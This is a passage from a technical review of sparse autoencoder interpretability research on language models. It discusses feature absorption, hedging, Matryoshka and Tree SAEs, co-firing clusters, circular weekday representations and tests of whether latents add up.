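It is uncertain how far this result extends. Each feature was on in half of all inputs, whereas most features in language are rare, and with two features per set there were no more pairs than individual features. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features as the sets grow and each pair becomes rare. Given the argument about dictionary size, that should hold only while the dictionary is too small to have an entry for every pair.

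### Absorption: a general latent with exceptions

Red and triangle can each occur without the other. When one feature implies another, the SAE tends to make a different mistake. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) trained an SAE with exactly four latents on data built from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was on 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The paper then made feature 1 a child of feature 0, so that it fired only when feature 0 was on, but still 5% of the time overall. The parent's latent now stopped firing whenever the child was on. The child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features, so the reconstruction was no less accurate. The SAE recovered features 2 and 3 as before.

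The penalty again explains the result. When parent and child each have their own latent, the average penalty per input is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. With absorption, the parent's latent fires on only 20% of inputs and the child's latent fires at strength 1.41 on 5%, which lowers the average to about 0.27. Shi and colleagues restate the argument using a family of dictionaries with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The parent's latent responds to $w_1 - \delta w_2$ and the child's decoder direction is $w_2 + \delta w_1$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the true directions. Every value of $\delta$ gives a perfect reconstruction, and the penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Their version doesn't penalize the child's decoder direction for growing longer, so the penalty on a joint activation at $\delta = 1$ is 1, not 1.41. The penalty also falls steadily if the directions keep length one. Their result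 covers only this family, so it doesn't show that the best dictionary overall must absorb.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent at layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's component along the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so both contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the latent's "starts with S" component.

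That is good causal evidence for one latent in one dictionary. Across many dictionaries, Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with both width and sparsity. These rates all come from the first-letter task and depend on three thresholds that the experimenters set by hand.

Absorption makes a list of active latents misleading, because a general concept can be missing from the list when a more specific one takes its place. If a "dog" latent is active and the "animal" latent is not, this is no evidence that the model has stopped representing animals.

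### Hedging and the choice of sparsity

An SAE with too few latents makes a different mistake, called hedging: it mixes correlated features to reduce reconstruction error. In one experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), a second feature was on 20% of the time when the first was on and 10% of the time otherwise. A narrow SAE with a weak L1 penalty (coefficient 0.001) blended some of the second feature into its latent for the first. With a coefficient of 0.1, it learned the first feature cleanly, because the blended latent would have fired slightly more often. An SAE with enough latents for both features learned both.

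Widening the dictionary or strengthening the penalty prevented hedging in this toy case, but both are associated with more absorption in language models.

Weakening the penalty doesn't reliably recover the parts either. Bal gave SAEs 128 latents for the 22 features described above, which fired independently and rarely. A TopK SAE with 4 active latents recovered the direction of every feature in all three runs. With 13 active latents, its reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller, but it recovered only 11% of the features. With an L1 SAE, recovery fell from 77% at the strongest penalty to 15% at the weakest. Shi and colleagues cite other work in which SAEs learned mixtures of correlated features when too few latents were active and degenerate mixtures when too many were. Its conclusion was that many common dictionaries keep too few latents active. In a toy model, one can choose the right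 number by checking against the true features. In a language model those are unknown, and choosing by reconstruction error, the obvious alternative, would have favored SAEs that recovered fewer features in Bal's experiment.

### Repairs

The best-known fix is the Matryoshka SAE, which puts its latents in a fixed order and learns several reconstructions at once. The first reconstruction uses a small initial group of latents, and each later one uses a larger group that includes the previous group, up to the full dictionary. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one. On the word "short", the first group has to reconstruct the activation without the "short" latent, so the error would increase if the "starts with S" latent didn't fire.

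*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a Matryoshka SAE correctly learned parent and child features from synthetic data with a known hierarchy, while a standard SAE did not. On another toy dataset, with correlations both within and between levels, neither could fully reconstruct the data, but a Matching Pursuit SAE recovered the hierarchy. When Cao and colleagues tested the Matching Pursuit SAE on GPT-2 small, it reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs but did worse than a plain TopK SAE on feature splitting and absorption. Success on a toy hierarchy is therefore weak evidence of how well an SAE will work on a language model.

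Jin and colleagues propose a consistency penalty called C2R. An L1 penalty adds up activity token by token. For two latents with similar directions, C2R takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations over a whole batch and adds the two results. Suppose the parent is on for 25 tokens in a batch of 100 and the child is on for 5 of those. The L1 penalty is 30 for clean latents and 27.1 with absorption, so it favors absorption. The C2R penalty is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} = 7.2$ for clean latents and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} = 7.6$ with absorption, which makes clean latents preferable. A weighting factor switches the penalty off for latents at right angles, which protects unrelated features. Absorption can still lower the C2R penalty when the leak is small. C2R is therefore guaranteed to discourage absorption only under a condition, which held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs in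 a trained SAE.

All the experiments with C2R are on language models. The table gives averages over five runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using about 65,000 latents with 100 active per token. Batch TopK is the baseline, and OrtSAE penalises similar directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Average highest cosine similarity to another latent | Preservation of the model's output (1 is perfect) |
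|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The Matryoshka SAE absorbs least here by Jin and colleagues' own numbers, although they write that C2R has the best absorption score. The Matryoshka SAE does preserve the output slightly less well. The ranges for C2R and OrtSAE overlap. On Llama-3-8B, the Matryoshka SAE again absorbed slightly less than C2R (0.035 against 0.041). C2R did better on Qwen3-8B, but even the baseline absorbed under 1% there.

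The third column is the usual measure of composition, on the reasoning that "red triangle" and "red square" latents overlap because both contain red. This measure can fail. In the two-dimensional experiment, the four composed latents were at right angles or opposite to one another, exactly like the true features, so a dictionary of pairs would have scored as well as a dictionary of single properties. A low score therefore shows that latents overlap little, but doesn't establish that each stands for one property.

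Tree SAEs build the hierarchy in directly. Each latent has at most one parent, and a latent with a parent can fire only when that parent does. During training, the method moves inactive children to parents that need more of them. Cao and colleagues compared four designs on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and slightly worse on composition, but they found considerably more parent-child pairs that passed a test of shared meaning.

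Firing together was a poor sign that two latents formed a hierarchy. A latent for expressions of time such as "morning" and "today" was also weakly active wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, which made the political latent look like its child. Another latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it counted as a parent of many unrelated latents by the co-firing criterion. An extra test therefore trains a probe for the child concept and requires both latents to be among the five whose directions match the probe best.

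Neither design guarantees that a second training run will find the same latents. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B over seven cycles. After each cycle they kept the smallest set of general latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on next-token prediction, and restarted the rest. Of about 65,000 latents, 197 were selected after both of the last two cycles, and reusing them improved several benchmark scores. These latents are therefore candidates for general features that the model uses, but the results don't rule out that they are compositions of other features.

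### Whether the model's own features are atomic

In a toy model, the experimenter defines red and triangle as the true features. A trained network might instead use "red triangle" as a single unit, especially if the two properties nearly always occur together in its data. Anders and colleagues raise this possibility about their own experiment, because every input in the first versions was a pair and the pairs could reasonably count as the natural units. Shi and colleagues note more generally that networks themselves sometimes merge correlated features. An SAE that learns the merged feature would then describe the network correctly, even though it wouldn't match the experimenter's list.

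The repairs have the same limitation. A Matryoshka or Tree SAE encourages a hierarchy whether or not the model has one. Measuring absorption rates in language models also requires assuming that a probe for "starts with S" has found something the model uses as a feature.

Toy results show that a composed latent, or a gap in where a general latent fires, can arise without any corresponding structure in the network. Absorption appeared with features at right angles, so it doesn't require superposition. Finding out whether a particular "red triangle" latent is such an artefact requires examining the model itself, for example by testing whether its later layers process the red in a red triangle the same way as the red in a red car.

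## Which features fire together in trained models

Outside toy models, there is no known list of true features to check latents against, but an SAE can be used to record which latents are active on the same tokens. If a model represents a red triangle by adding red and triangle, a "red" latent and a "triangle" latent should both fire on tokens where it represents a red triangle. Inferring composition from co-firing is much less reliable, because latents also fire together when they share a topic, when the text is ambiguous, or when the SAE has split one concept into several latents.

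### From joint counts to a similarity score

Suppose latent A fires on 40 of 1,000 tokens, latent B on 50, and both on 30. If they fired independently, they would fire together on about 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 2 tokens. The actual count is fifteen times that, so their firings are correlated. The count of 30 means little without the firing rates, because a latent C that fires on 600 of the 1,000 tokens would fire together with B on about 30 tokens by chance.

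Researchers usually correct for this by turning the counts into a similarity score. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does, which gives 30/60 = 0.5 for A and B. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) compares it with four other measures. The table applies all five to both pairs.

| Measure | Definition | A and B | B and C |
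|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | both ÷ at least one | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Dice | 2 × both ÷ sum of the two totals | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Overlap | both ÷ the smaller total | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Simple matching | (both + neither) ÷ all tokens | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Phi | correlation of the two on-off records | 0.66 | 0.00 |

For A and B, the phi coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{30\cdot 940-10\cdot 20}{\sqrt{40\cdot 960\cdot 50\cdot 950}} \approx 0.66$$

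where 940 is the number of tokens on which neither fires, and 10 and 20 are the numbers on which only A or only B does. Phi is the only measure here that is always zero when two latents fire together exactly as often as chance predicts. Simple matching would still give 0.91 if A and B never fired together, because both are silent on most tokens. Jaccard similarity depends on firing rates too. By chance alone it would be about 0.02 for A and B, but 0.33 for two latents that each fire on half of all tokens.

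Latents like C exist in practice. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that dense latents, which fire very often, tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. When they removed the subspace that these latents span and trained a new SAE, fewer dense latents appeared, so the latents probably reflect something in the model rather than just training noise. Still, a latent that fires on most tokens will also fire on most triangles, so its firing on them isn't evidence that it has anything to do with triangles.

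Co-firing counts can also miss combinations that an SAE represents with a single latent. If an SAE has a "red triangle" latent, the separate "red" and "triangle" latents may not fire, leaving no joint firing to count. Features that nearly always occur together may be the hardest to study this way. In experiments on synthetic data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that its SAE training algorithm recovered the features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a critical level.

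### Clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured co-firing in two small open models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small they used seven existing SAEs, each twice as wide as the last, from 768 to 49,152 latents. For Gemma they used SAEs that Google had released for several layers, and took their case studies from SAEs with about 16,000 latents. They looked for clusters within single layers, though other researchers have built co-firing networks across layers.

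In GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues counted a latent as active only above a strength of 1.5, to reduce noise. They counted how often latents fired together on single tokens, converted the counts to Jaccard similarities and drew a graph with latents as points and similarities as weighted edges. The graph had a huge number of weak edges, so they searched for a cutoff at which no connected group had more than 200 latents and removed the edges below it. This left some latents with no edges and the others in small clusters. In Gemma, the search gave a very high cutoff because so many latents fired together on the marker that opens each text, so they excluded such special tokens.

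Most latents were isolated, and a small fraction belonged to clusters. Many pairs fired together less often than they would if they were independent, and some fired together much more often. As dictionaries got wider, pairs fired together less, clusters got smaller, and the share of latents in clusters fell and then levelled off.

Clarke and colleagues summarise this by saying that most latents are independent, but a latent counts as isolated if it has no edge above the cutoff, even if it has many moderate links. The size of the largest cluster determined the cutoff, so the cutoff can differ between dictionaries.

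Part of the decline with width occurs because wider dictionaries have more possible pairs. The average number of active latents per token in GPT-2 Small levelled off at around 30, which makes 435 active pairs. A dictionary of 12,288 latents has 75 million possible pairs and one of 49,152 has 1.2 billion, so the average pair would fire together a sixteenth as often in the larger dictionary even if the latents were no more independent. Pairs firing together *more than expected* also became less common, which is better evidence of greater independence.

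Clarke and colleagues find that trend reassuring, since independent latents are easier to interpret one at a time. But they also point out that a larger SAE has room for more composed latents, as in the toy models, and that these would reduce co-firing even if nothing in the language model were different. A wide dictionary with little co-firing may therefore contain cleaner features or more composed latents, and you can't tell which from the co-firing counts.

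### "Some of", "Monday" and "how"

For the case studies in Gemma, Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable clusters among those with five to seven latents, so the examples show what kinds of cluster exist but not how common each kind is. Clusters in Gemma were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 Small, and the most active latents on a token were more often outside the cluster.

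One cluster at layer 12 of Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. Its main latents respond to "one of", "one of" a stated number, "some of" and "all of". The "one of" latent stays active throughout the cluster, while the others are active only some of the time. When the "some of" and "all of" latents are both active, the text usually describes an amount in between, such as "most of the state's power grid". A stronger "some of" latent goes with phrases like "many of", and a stronger "all of" latent goes with phrases like "almost all of". The latent for "one of" a stated number fires together with the "all of" latent on "each of" and "both of".

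The mixtures are predictable from the parts, which is why Clarke and colleagues call this composition. But "most" lies between "some" and "all" on a scale, rather than combining them the way a red triangle combines red and triangle. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes geometry that would produce the same pattern. In an SAE that uses a ReLU, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so several latents fire together where their sides overlap. For example, if one latent fires below 90% on a scale from none to all and another fires above 50%, both fire between 50% and 90%. That is roughly where people say "most of", though neither latent stands for "most".

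The amount of mixing also depends on the SAE. The Gemma dictionary in this example has an average L0 of about 80. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in a sparser dictionary (L0 of 22) for the same layer, with more distinct categories and apparently less mixing. The language model was the same, so at least some of the mixing comes from the dictionary.

**Weekdays.** A cluster at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small is closer to the coloured shapes. It has eight latents, one for each day of the week plus a hub. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front. The "Monday" latent fires on both, and when there is no space the hub also fires, about as strongly. So day and spacing seem to have separate latents. The hub would look like another "Tuesday" latent to someone who saw only the texts that activate it most strongly, because its role is visible only alongside the other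 seven. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs for British and American spelling, and for pairs like "German" and "Germans".

Clusters can also miss members, since related latents don't always fire together. The cluster for months has no latent for May, although the dictionary contains one. A Gemma cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". A linear probe for number words was closest in direction to the "one" latent, yet that latent rarely fired with the others. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause.

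At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a cluster of five latents fires on different uses of "how": degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how doctors can ethically use") and questions ("How are ya?"). The latents for the relevant use dominate when that use is clear, but activity is divided between latents when it is unclear, as in "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. A Gemma cluster for possessives behaves similarly, with one latent for objects, another for named people or groups and a third for generic people such as "the sellers".

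These latents may fire together because the model has not settled on one reading. If "question" and "degree" are both active, we can't conclude that the model represents a question about degree. Clarke and colleagues suggest using such mixtures to measure a model's uncertainty, but their evidence consists of example texts and activation strengths. Using the mixtures this way would require an independent check, such as comparing them with how people read the same phrases or how the model continues the text.

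### Lobes that follow the topic

Measured co-firing also depends on the length of text within which two latents must both fire to be counted. Li and Michaud's group looked for large groups of related latents in Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 12. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of texts, and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. A "red" latent in the first sentence of a block and a "triangle" latent in the last would count, even if the text contained no red triangle.

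In long blocks, many latents fire together by chance. A latent that fires at random on one token in a hundred will fire in about 92% of blocks, and two such latents will both fire in about 85% of blocks. Phi corrects for this chance overlap, but not for the fact that the tokens in a block usually come from one document on one topic.

Li and colleagues divided the latents into a few groups, which they call lobes, using only the co-occurrence scores. The division into two lobes separated code and mathematics from English prose. The division into three also split the English group, separating short messages and dialogue from scientific papers.

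They then checked whether latents in the same lobe also had similar decoder directions. A classifier that predicted a latent's lobe from its direction scored 74 standard deviations above the score for random directions. A second test compared the lobes with groups based only on direction, and the result was 954 standard deviations above chance. These figures show that direction and lobe are related, but they don't measure how strongly.

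Shared topics are the obvious explanation for the lobes. A latent for semicolons and a latent for loops will both fire in code, even if neither modifies the other. Counting only latents that fire on the same token reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A latent that fires on every token of a legal document will fire together with a "plural noun" latent on the word "plaintiffs". A better check holds the topic constant and changes one property, for example by comparing red triangles with blue triangles in the same geometry lesson.

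### Circles, and concepts in pieces

A model may also use several dimensions for a single concept, which an SAE then has to cover with several latents. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, investigated such features. (Smith cited an earlier version of the paper against the strong feature hypothesis.)

Two numbers could form one two-dimensional feature or be two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that exclude each other, if each breed has its own direction. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical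 positions, and they do not exclude each other, because both are nonzero for most points.

Real data never fit the definition of irreducibility perfectly, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each candidate fit. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, without using co-firing, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found three groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, respectively, lie in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined irreducibility score. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups. Clarke and colleagues, who started from co-firing, also found a ring of weekdays, which makes the ring less likely to be an artifact of either method.

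Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Two larger open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered 31 and 29 of 49 weekday prompts correctly, and 125 and 143 of 144 similar prompts about months. GPT-2 also has a circle of weekdays but got only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts right, about what guessing would achieve, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

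In the two larger models, the experimenters moved the representation of the day to another point on its circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. Moving it from Monday's point to Thursday's should change the answer to "two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector. In layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted in the plane that the SAE groups had identified had about 78% of the effect of one fitted directly to the activations. When the experimenters applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle still worked well, but the other had almost no effect.

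For these prompts, that is good evidence that the model uses position on the circle. It also makes active latents harder to interpret, because when "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents are both partly active, the model may be representing a point between them. For example, Mistral's vectors for "very late on Monday" lay nearer to Tuesday on the circle.

### Pieces that avoid each other

The most recent of these studies, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), examined Llama 3.1 8B with five types of SAE. A manifold is a curved shape on which a concept such as temperature, colour or date varies smoothly. An SAE could represent it with a small set of latents that fire together everywhere on the shape. It could also tile the shape, giving each latent its own region, so that the latents rarely fire together. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture, with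 many partly redundant latents covering overlapping regions. Latents that represent parts of the same concept can therefore fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. Tiling could explain some of the pairs that fired together less often than chance in the GPT-2 and Gemma study, though nobody tested this there.

Most of the SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit of a year, firing once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A "last digit 7" latent and a "1980s" latent would together identify 1987, so ten digit latents and ten decade latents could cover a century. This looks like a compositional code for a single continuous concept.

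Bhalla and colleagues wanted to distinguish latents that jointly represent a manifold from latents for different concepts that merely appear in the same texts. They fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to the on-off pattern of the latents:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and $h_i$ accounts for how often the latent fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents fire together more often than expected from the model's other terms, and negative if they fire together less often. For example, if "bark" and "leash" latents fire together only because both fire with "dog", the coupling between them should be close to zero.

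Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using the top three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given the other separated the concepts most clearly. Similarity of decoder directions separated them less clearly, although Engels's group had used it to find its circles. Nine latents are too few to show which method is better in general. On a full dictionary, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group that nobody had labelled beforehand, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific texts.

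The couplings remove indirect links, but some accidental ones remain. "Salt" and "pepper" latents could have a strong positive coupling just because writers often mention the two together. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis a workaround, because latents that respond to several things obscure the signal.

### Shared neurons for related concepts

Any pattern in the co-firing of SAE latents could come from the dictionary. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked instead at which of the model's own neurons fire together. They arranged the activations of an MLP layer in a table $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product:

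$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, which Shafran and colleagues treat as a feature. The numbers in $Y$ are the amounts of each feature on each token. They can't be negative, so features can only add to one another. The method also sets all but the largest weights in each group to zero.

Every pair of features for the seven days of the week shared many of their top neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the working days, and the day features had little in common with randomly chosen features. Factoring the features again into fewer groups merged single days into broader features such as "weekend" and then "day of the week".

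Shafran and colleagues then amplified groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that". Amplifying the neurons common to all weekday features raised the scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying those specific to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six days by 0.1 to 1.2. The pattern was less clear for some other days. Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6, and Tuesday's raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and mostly lowered the other days' scores.

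So the shared neurons seem to encode "some day of the week" and the others select which one. If the effects added up, amplifying both the shared neurons and Monday's would raise "Monday" by 7.8 and "Tuesday" by 4.9. The experimenters amplified the groups separately, so they didn't test this.

This is stronger evidence than co-firing alone, because it shows how the groups affect the output. It also suggests that when a wide SAE splits one latent into several narrower ones, it may be following a division that the model makes. But the factorization has its own bias towards parts that add, and the experiments used at most 400 features. Monday and weekday also combine differently from red and triangle, because Monday is a type of weekday, while red and triangle can occur without each other.

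### Grids and paths

That difference suggests a way to sort clusters of latents. If two properties can vary separately, their latents should fill a grid, with each colour latent firing alongside each shape latent. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 Small comes close to a grid, since each day appears with and without a space, and eight latents can cover the fourteen tokens. The mixtures of "some of" and "all of" form something more like a path, where one latent's activation falls as the other's rises. This fits a single graded quantity better than two independent properties. The test works less well when the properties tend to occur together in the text, as snow and white do.

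Comparing dictionaries of different widths could help distinguish composition from ambiguity. Clarke and colleagues expect clusters from composition to shrink as wider SAEs learn composed latents. Clusters from ambiguity might persist or even grow, because an SAE with a latent for each finer meaning would still activate several of them on an ambiguous phrase. Clarke and colleagues haven't measured the two kinds of cluster separately. Even if composition clusters do shrink, it remains uncertain whether the model stores the parts. In one GPT-2 cluster, five latents track a character's position within a short stretch of a web address, but Clarke and colleagues note that a larger SAE could have a latent for each position.

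All of these comparisons assume that the labels are right. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a latent fires on both tigers and cars. If another fires on both tigers and dogs, the two will fire together only on tigers, even though their labels would suggest a mixture of tiger, car and dog. A dictionary has many possible combinations like this. Zhang and colleagues prove when suitable latents could exist, but they don't prove that training finds them. Their experiments also used synthetic points and embeddings of images and sentences instead of a language model's internal activations. In a language model, one could check for misleading labels by looking at the texts on which *both* latents fire, as well as the top examples for each.

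## Tests of whether active features add up

Records of which features fire together come from ordinary text, where many things vary at once. A more controlled test changes a phrase by one word. If features add, the latents active at "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should be those of a plain "shovel" plus those of "yellow". Bolik and colleagues ran this test on synthetic data and then on eight language models.

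### Wide dictionaries pass on synthetic data

In the toy version, 10, 50 or 100 features had nearly perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature was on in 20% of the training inputs, independently of the others and always at strength one. After training SAEs on the sums, the experimenters presented feature $i$ alone, feature $j$ alone and then both together. They compared the active set for the pair, $S_{ij}$, with the union $U = S_i \cup S_j$:

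$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U|}{|U|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U|}{|S_{ij}|}$$

Recall falls when latents that fire for one feature alone don't fire for the pair, and precision falls when the pair activates latents that neither feature activates alone. An SAE that represents a red triangle with a "red triangle" latent instead of its "red" and "triangle" latents would score zero on both.

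Most scores were between 0.8 and 1. The worst results came from narrow SAEs trained on ten features, which failed to activate some expected latents but rarely activated unexpected ones. In a 1,000-dimensional version with up to 5,000 features, very narrow SAEs failed, and the scores rose sharply once the number of latents was comparable to the number of features. A third version used feature directions from a trained Gemma SAE. Its scores dipped at about 200 latents and recovered in wider SAEs. Some of the narrowest SAEs also scored well, but probably because many different inputs activated the same few coarse latents.

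So an SAE can pass the union test, at least under favourable conditions. No feature in this experiment implied another, and no pair occurred together more often than chance, so the data lacked the correlations that produced composed latents and absorption in other toy experiments.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

For the language models, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 chains of phrases. Each chain starts with a noun and adds as many as five compatible adjectives for properties such as colour, size or condition. They put every phrase in the same sentence frame, "This is a ...", and recorded the active latents only at the noun, where attention can have added information from the adjectives.

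Their main measure is the lost-latent rate. If $t_0$ is the bare noun, $t_k$ is the phrase with $k$ adjectives and $S_\ell(t)$ is the active set at the noun in layer $\ell$, the rate is

$$R_\ell^{(k)} = \frac{|S_\ell(t_0) \setminus S_\ell(t_k)|}{|S_\ell(t_0)|}$$

The numerator counts the latents that were on for the bare noun and are off for the longer phrase. If "shovel" activates 100 latents and 65 of them stay on in "yellow shovel", the rate is 35%. The rate doesn't include newly active latents, so it could be zero even if the longer phrase activated many new ones.

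The rates were typically between 20% and 60%, and they rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. In deeper layers, a single adjective turned off about half of the noun's latents, and going from one adjective to five added roughly another 20 percentage points. The first adjective had the largest effect, and later adjectives usually turned off fewer latents when each phrase was compared with the one before it.

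Some of these losses may be legitimate. The noun directly follows the article in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", so a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should turn off. This would help explain why the first adjective matters most. "Broken lamp" could also reasonably lose a latent for things that give light. Comparing "yellow shovel" with "red shovel" would hold the grammar constant and change only the colour. The comparisons between later phrases in a chain come closer to this, because both phrases already contain an adjective, and they still showed substantial losses.

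TopK SAEs can't pass this test because they keep a fixed number of latents active, so they can gain latents only by losing others. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries in this study are TopK SAEs, so the latents they lose are not evidence against additivity. The Gemma and Mistral dictionaries can vary the number of active latents, although their training also encourages them to keep it low.

In a simpler task, Bolik and colleagues also grouped words by the overlap of their active sets and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer scored about 0.30, against 0.43 for groups based on the raw activations. A few Gemma dictionaries did slightly better than the raw activations, but most did worse. Neither method reproduced people's judgements of which members are typical, such as a robin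 being a more typical bird than a penguin. Active sets therefore carry some information about meaning, but there is little reason to expect them to change as a person's description of the object would.

### Where the lost latents went

A lost latent is off at one position in one layer, but the concept might still be present elsewhere. To check, the experimenters applied the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred to earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest of the five Gemma models in the study, few of the latents lost in early layers had been active in a previous layer. The share rose to roughly 60% for latents lost in the middle layers, then fell again in later layers. Most of these previously active latents had been active on the noun itself. The share of lost latents that had been active in a previous layer was about 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 80% in Mistral 7B, where SAEs were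 available for only a few layers.

Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that the model still uses many of the lost latents, and that the SAE misses them because it is applied at only one point in the computation. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because activity in an earlier layer doesn't show that later layers depend on it, and they didn't test for dependence by ablating the latents. An SAE may also be inaccurate on activations from a layer it wasn't trained on.

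A second check used the pre-activation, the value the encoder computes for a latent before the nonlinearity sets low values to zero. A strongly negative pre-activation means that the activation vector points away from the latent's direction, and one near zero means that the vector has little component along it. The Gemma SAEs use a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold $\theta$ learned for each latent, so Bolik and colleagues counted pre-activations between $-\theta$ and $\theta$ as near zero. For SAEs without a learned threshold, they used 0.1 in place of $\theta$.

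In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. The adjective apparently weakened these directions without reversing them. In Mistral 7B, however, nearly all such latents were negative, and GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern.

The lost-latent rate is hard to interpret because the near-zero band extends up to the threshold. With a threshold of 2, a latent whose pre-activation drops from 2.1 to 1.9 counts as lost, and so does one that drops from 20 to 0. The rate may therefore overstate how much the representation changes. Reporting how much activation strength the noun loses, as well as how many latents, would help.

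### Interference and absorption as explanations

Decoder directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so adding "yellow" could lower the reading of an unrelated latent even if the model doesn't change how it represents "shovel". Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random mixtures of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the noun's activation, with each mixture scaled to the activation's length. In some layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive coefficients turned off about as many latents as real adjectives did. But these losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas losses from real adjectives tended to increase with depth. In the other models, positive, negative and mixed coefficients all caused heavy losses, although real adjectives had affected all the models to a similar degree.

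They conclude that interference may contribute to the losses but doesn't explain them on its own. This seems right for generic interference. The simulation is weaker evidence about specific interference, because an adjective adds a few particular directions rather than hundreds of random ones.

Absorption could also explain the lost latents, since a general latent might not fire when a more specific one does. If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should lose fewer latents, because their training discourages it. The Gemma SAEs in the study are all Matryoshka SAEs, and they followed broadly the same trends as the others. But the other SAEs belong to different models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE type from that of the model. Testing a Matryoshka and a standard SAE on the same model would be more informative.

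The experiment is good evidence that the set of active latents is not a list of concepts that only grows as a description becomes more detailed. It is weaker evidence about the language model itself, because every measurement went through an SAE. The model's representation of "yellow shovel" might be almost exactly the sum of its representations of "yellow" and "shovel", even if the SAE encodes that sum with a different set of latents.

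### Splitting latents into meta-latents

Such a change in selection would be less surprising if the latents weren't single concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, investigated whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

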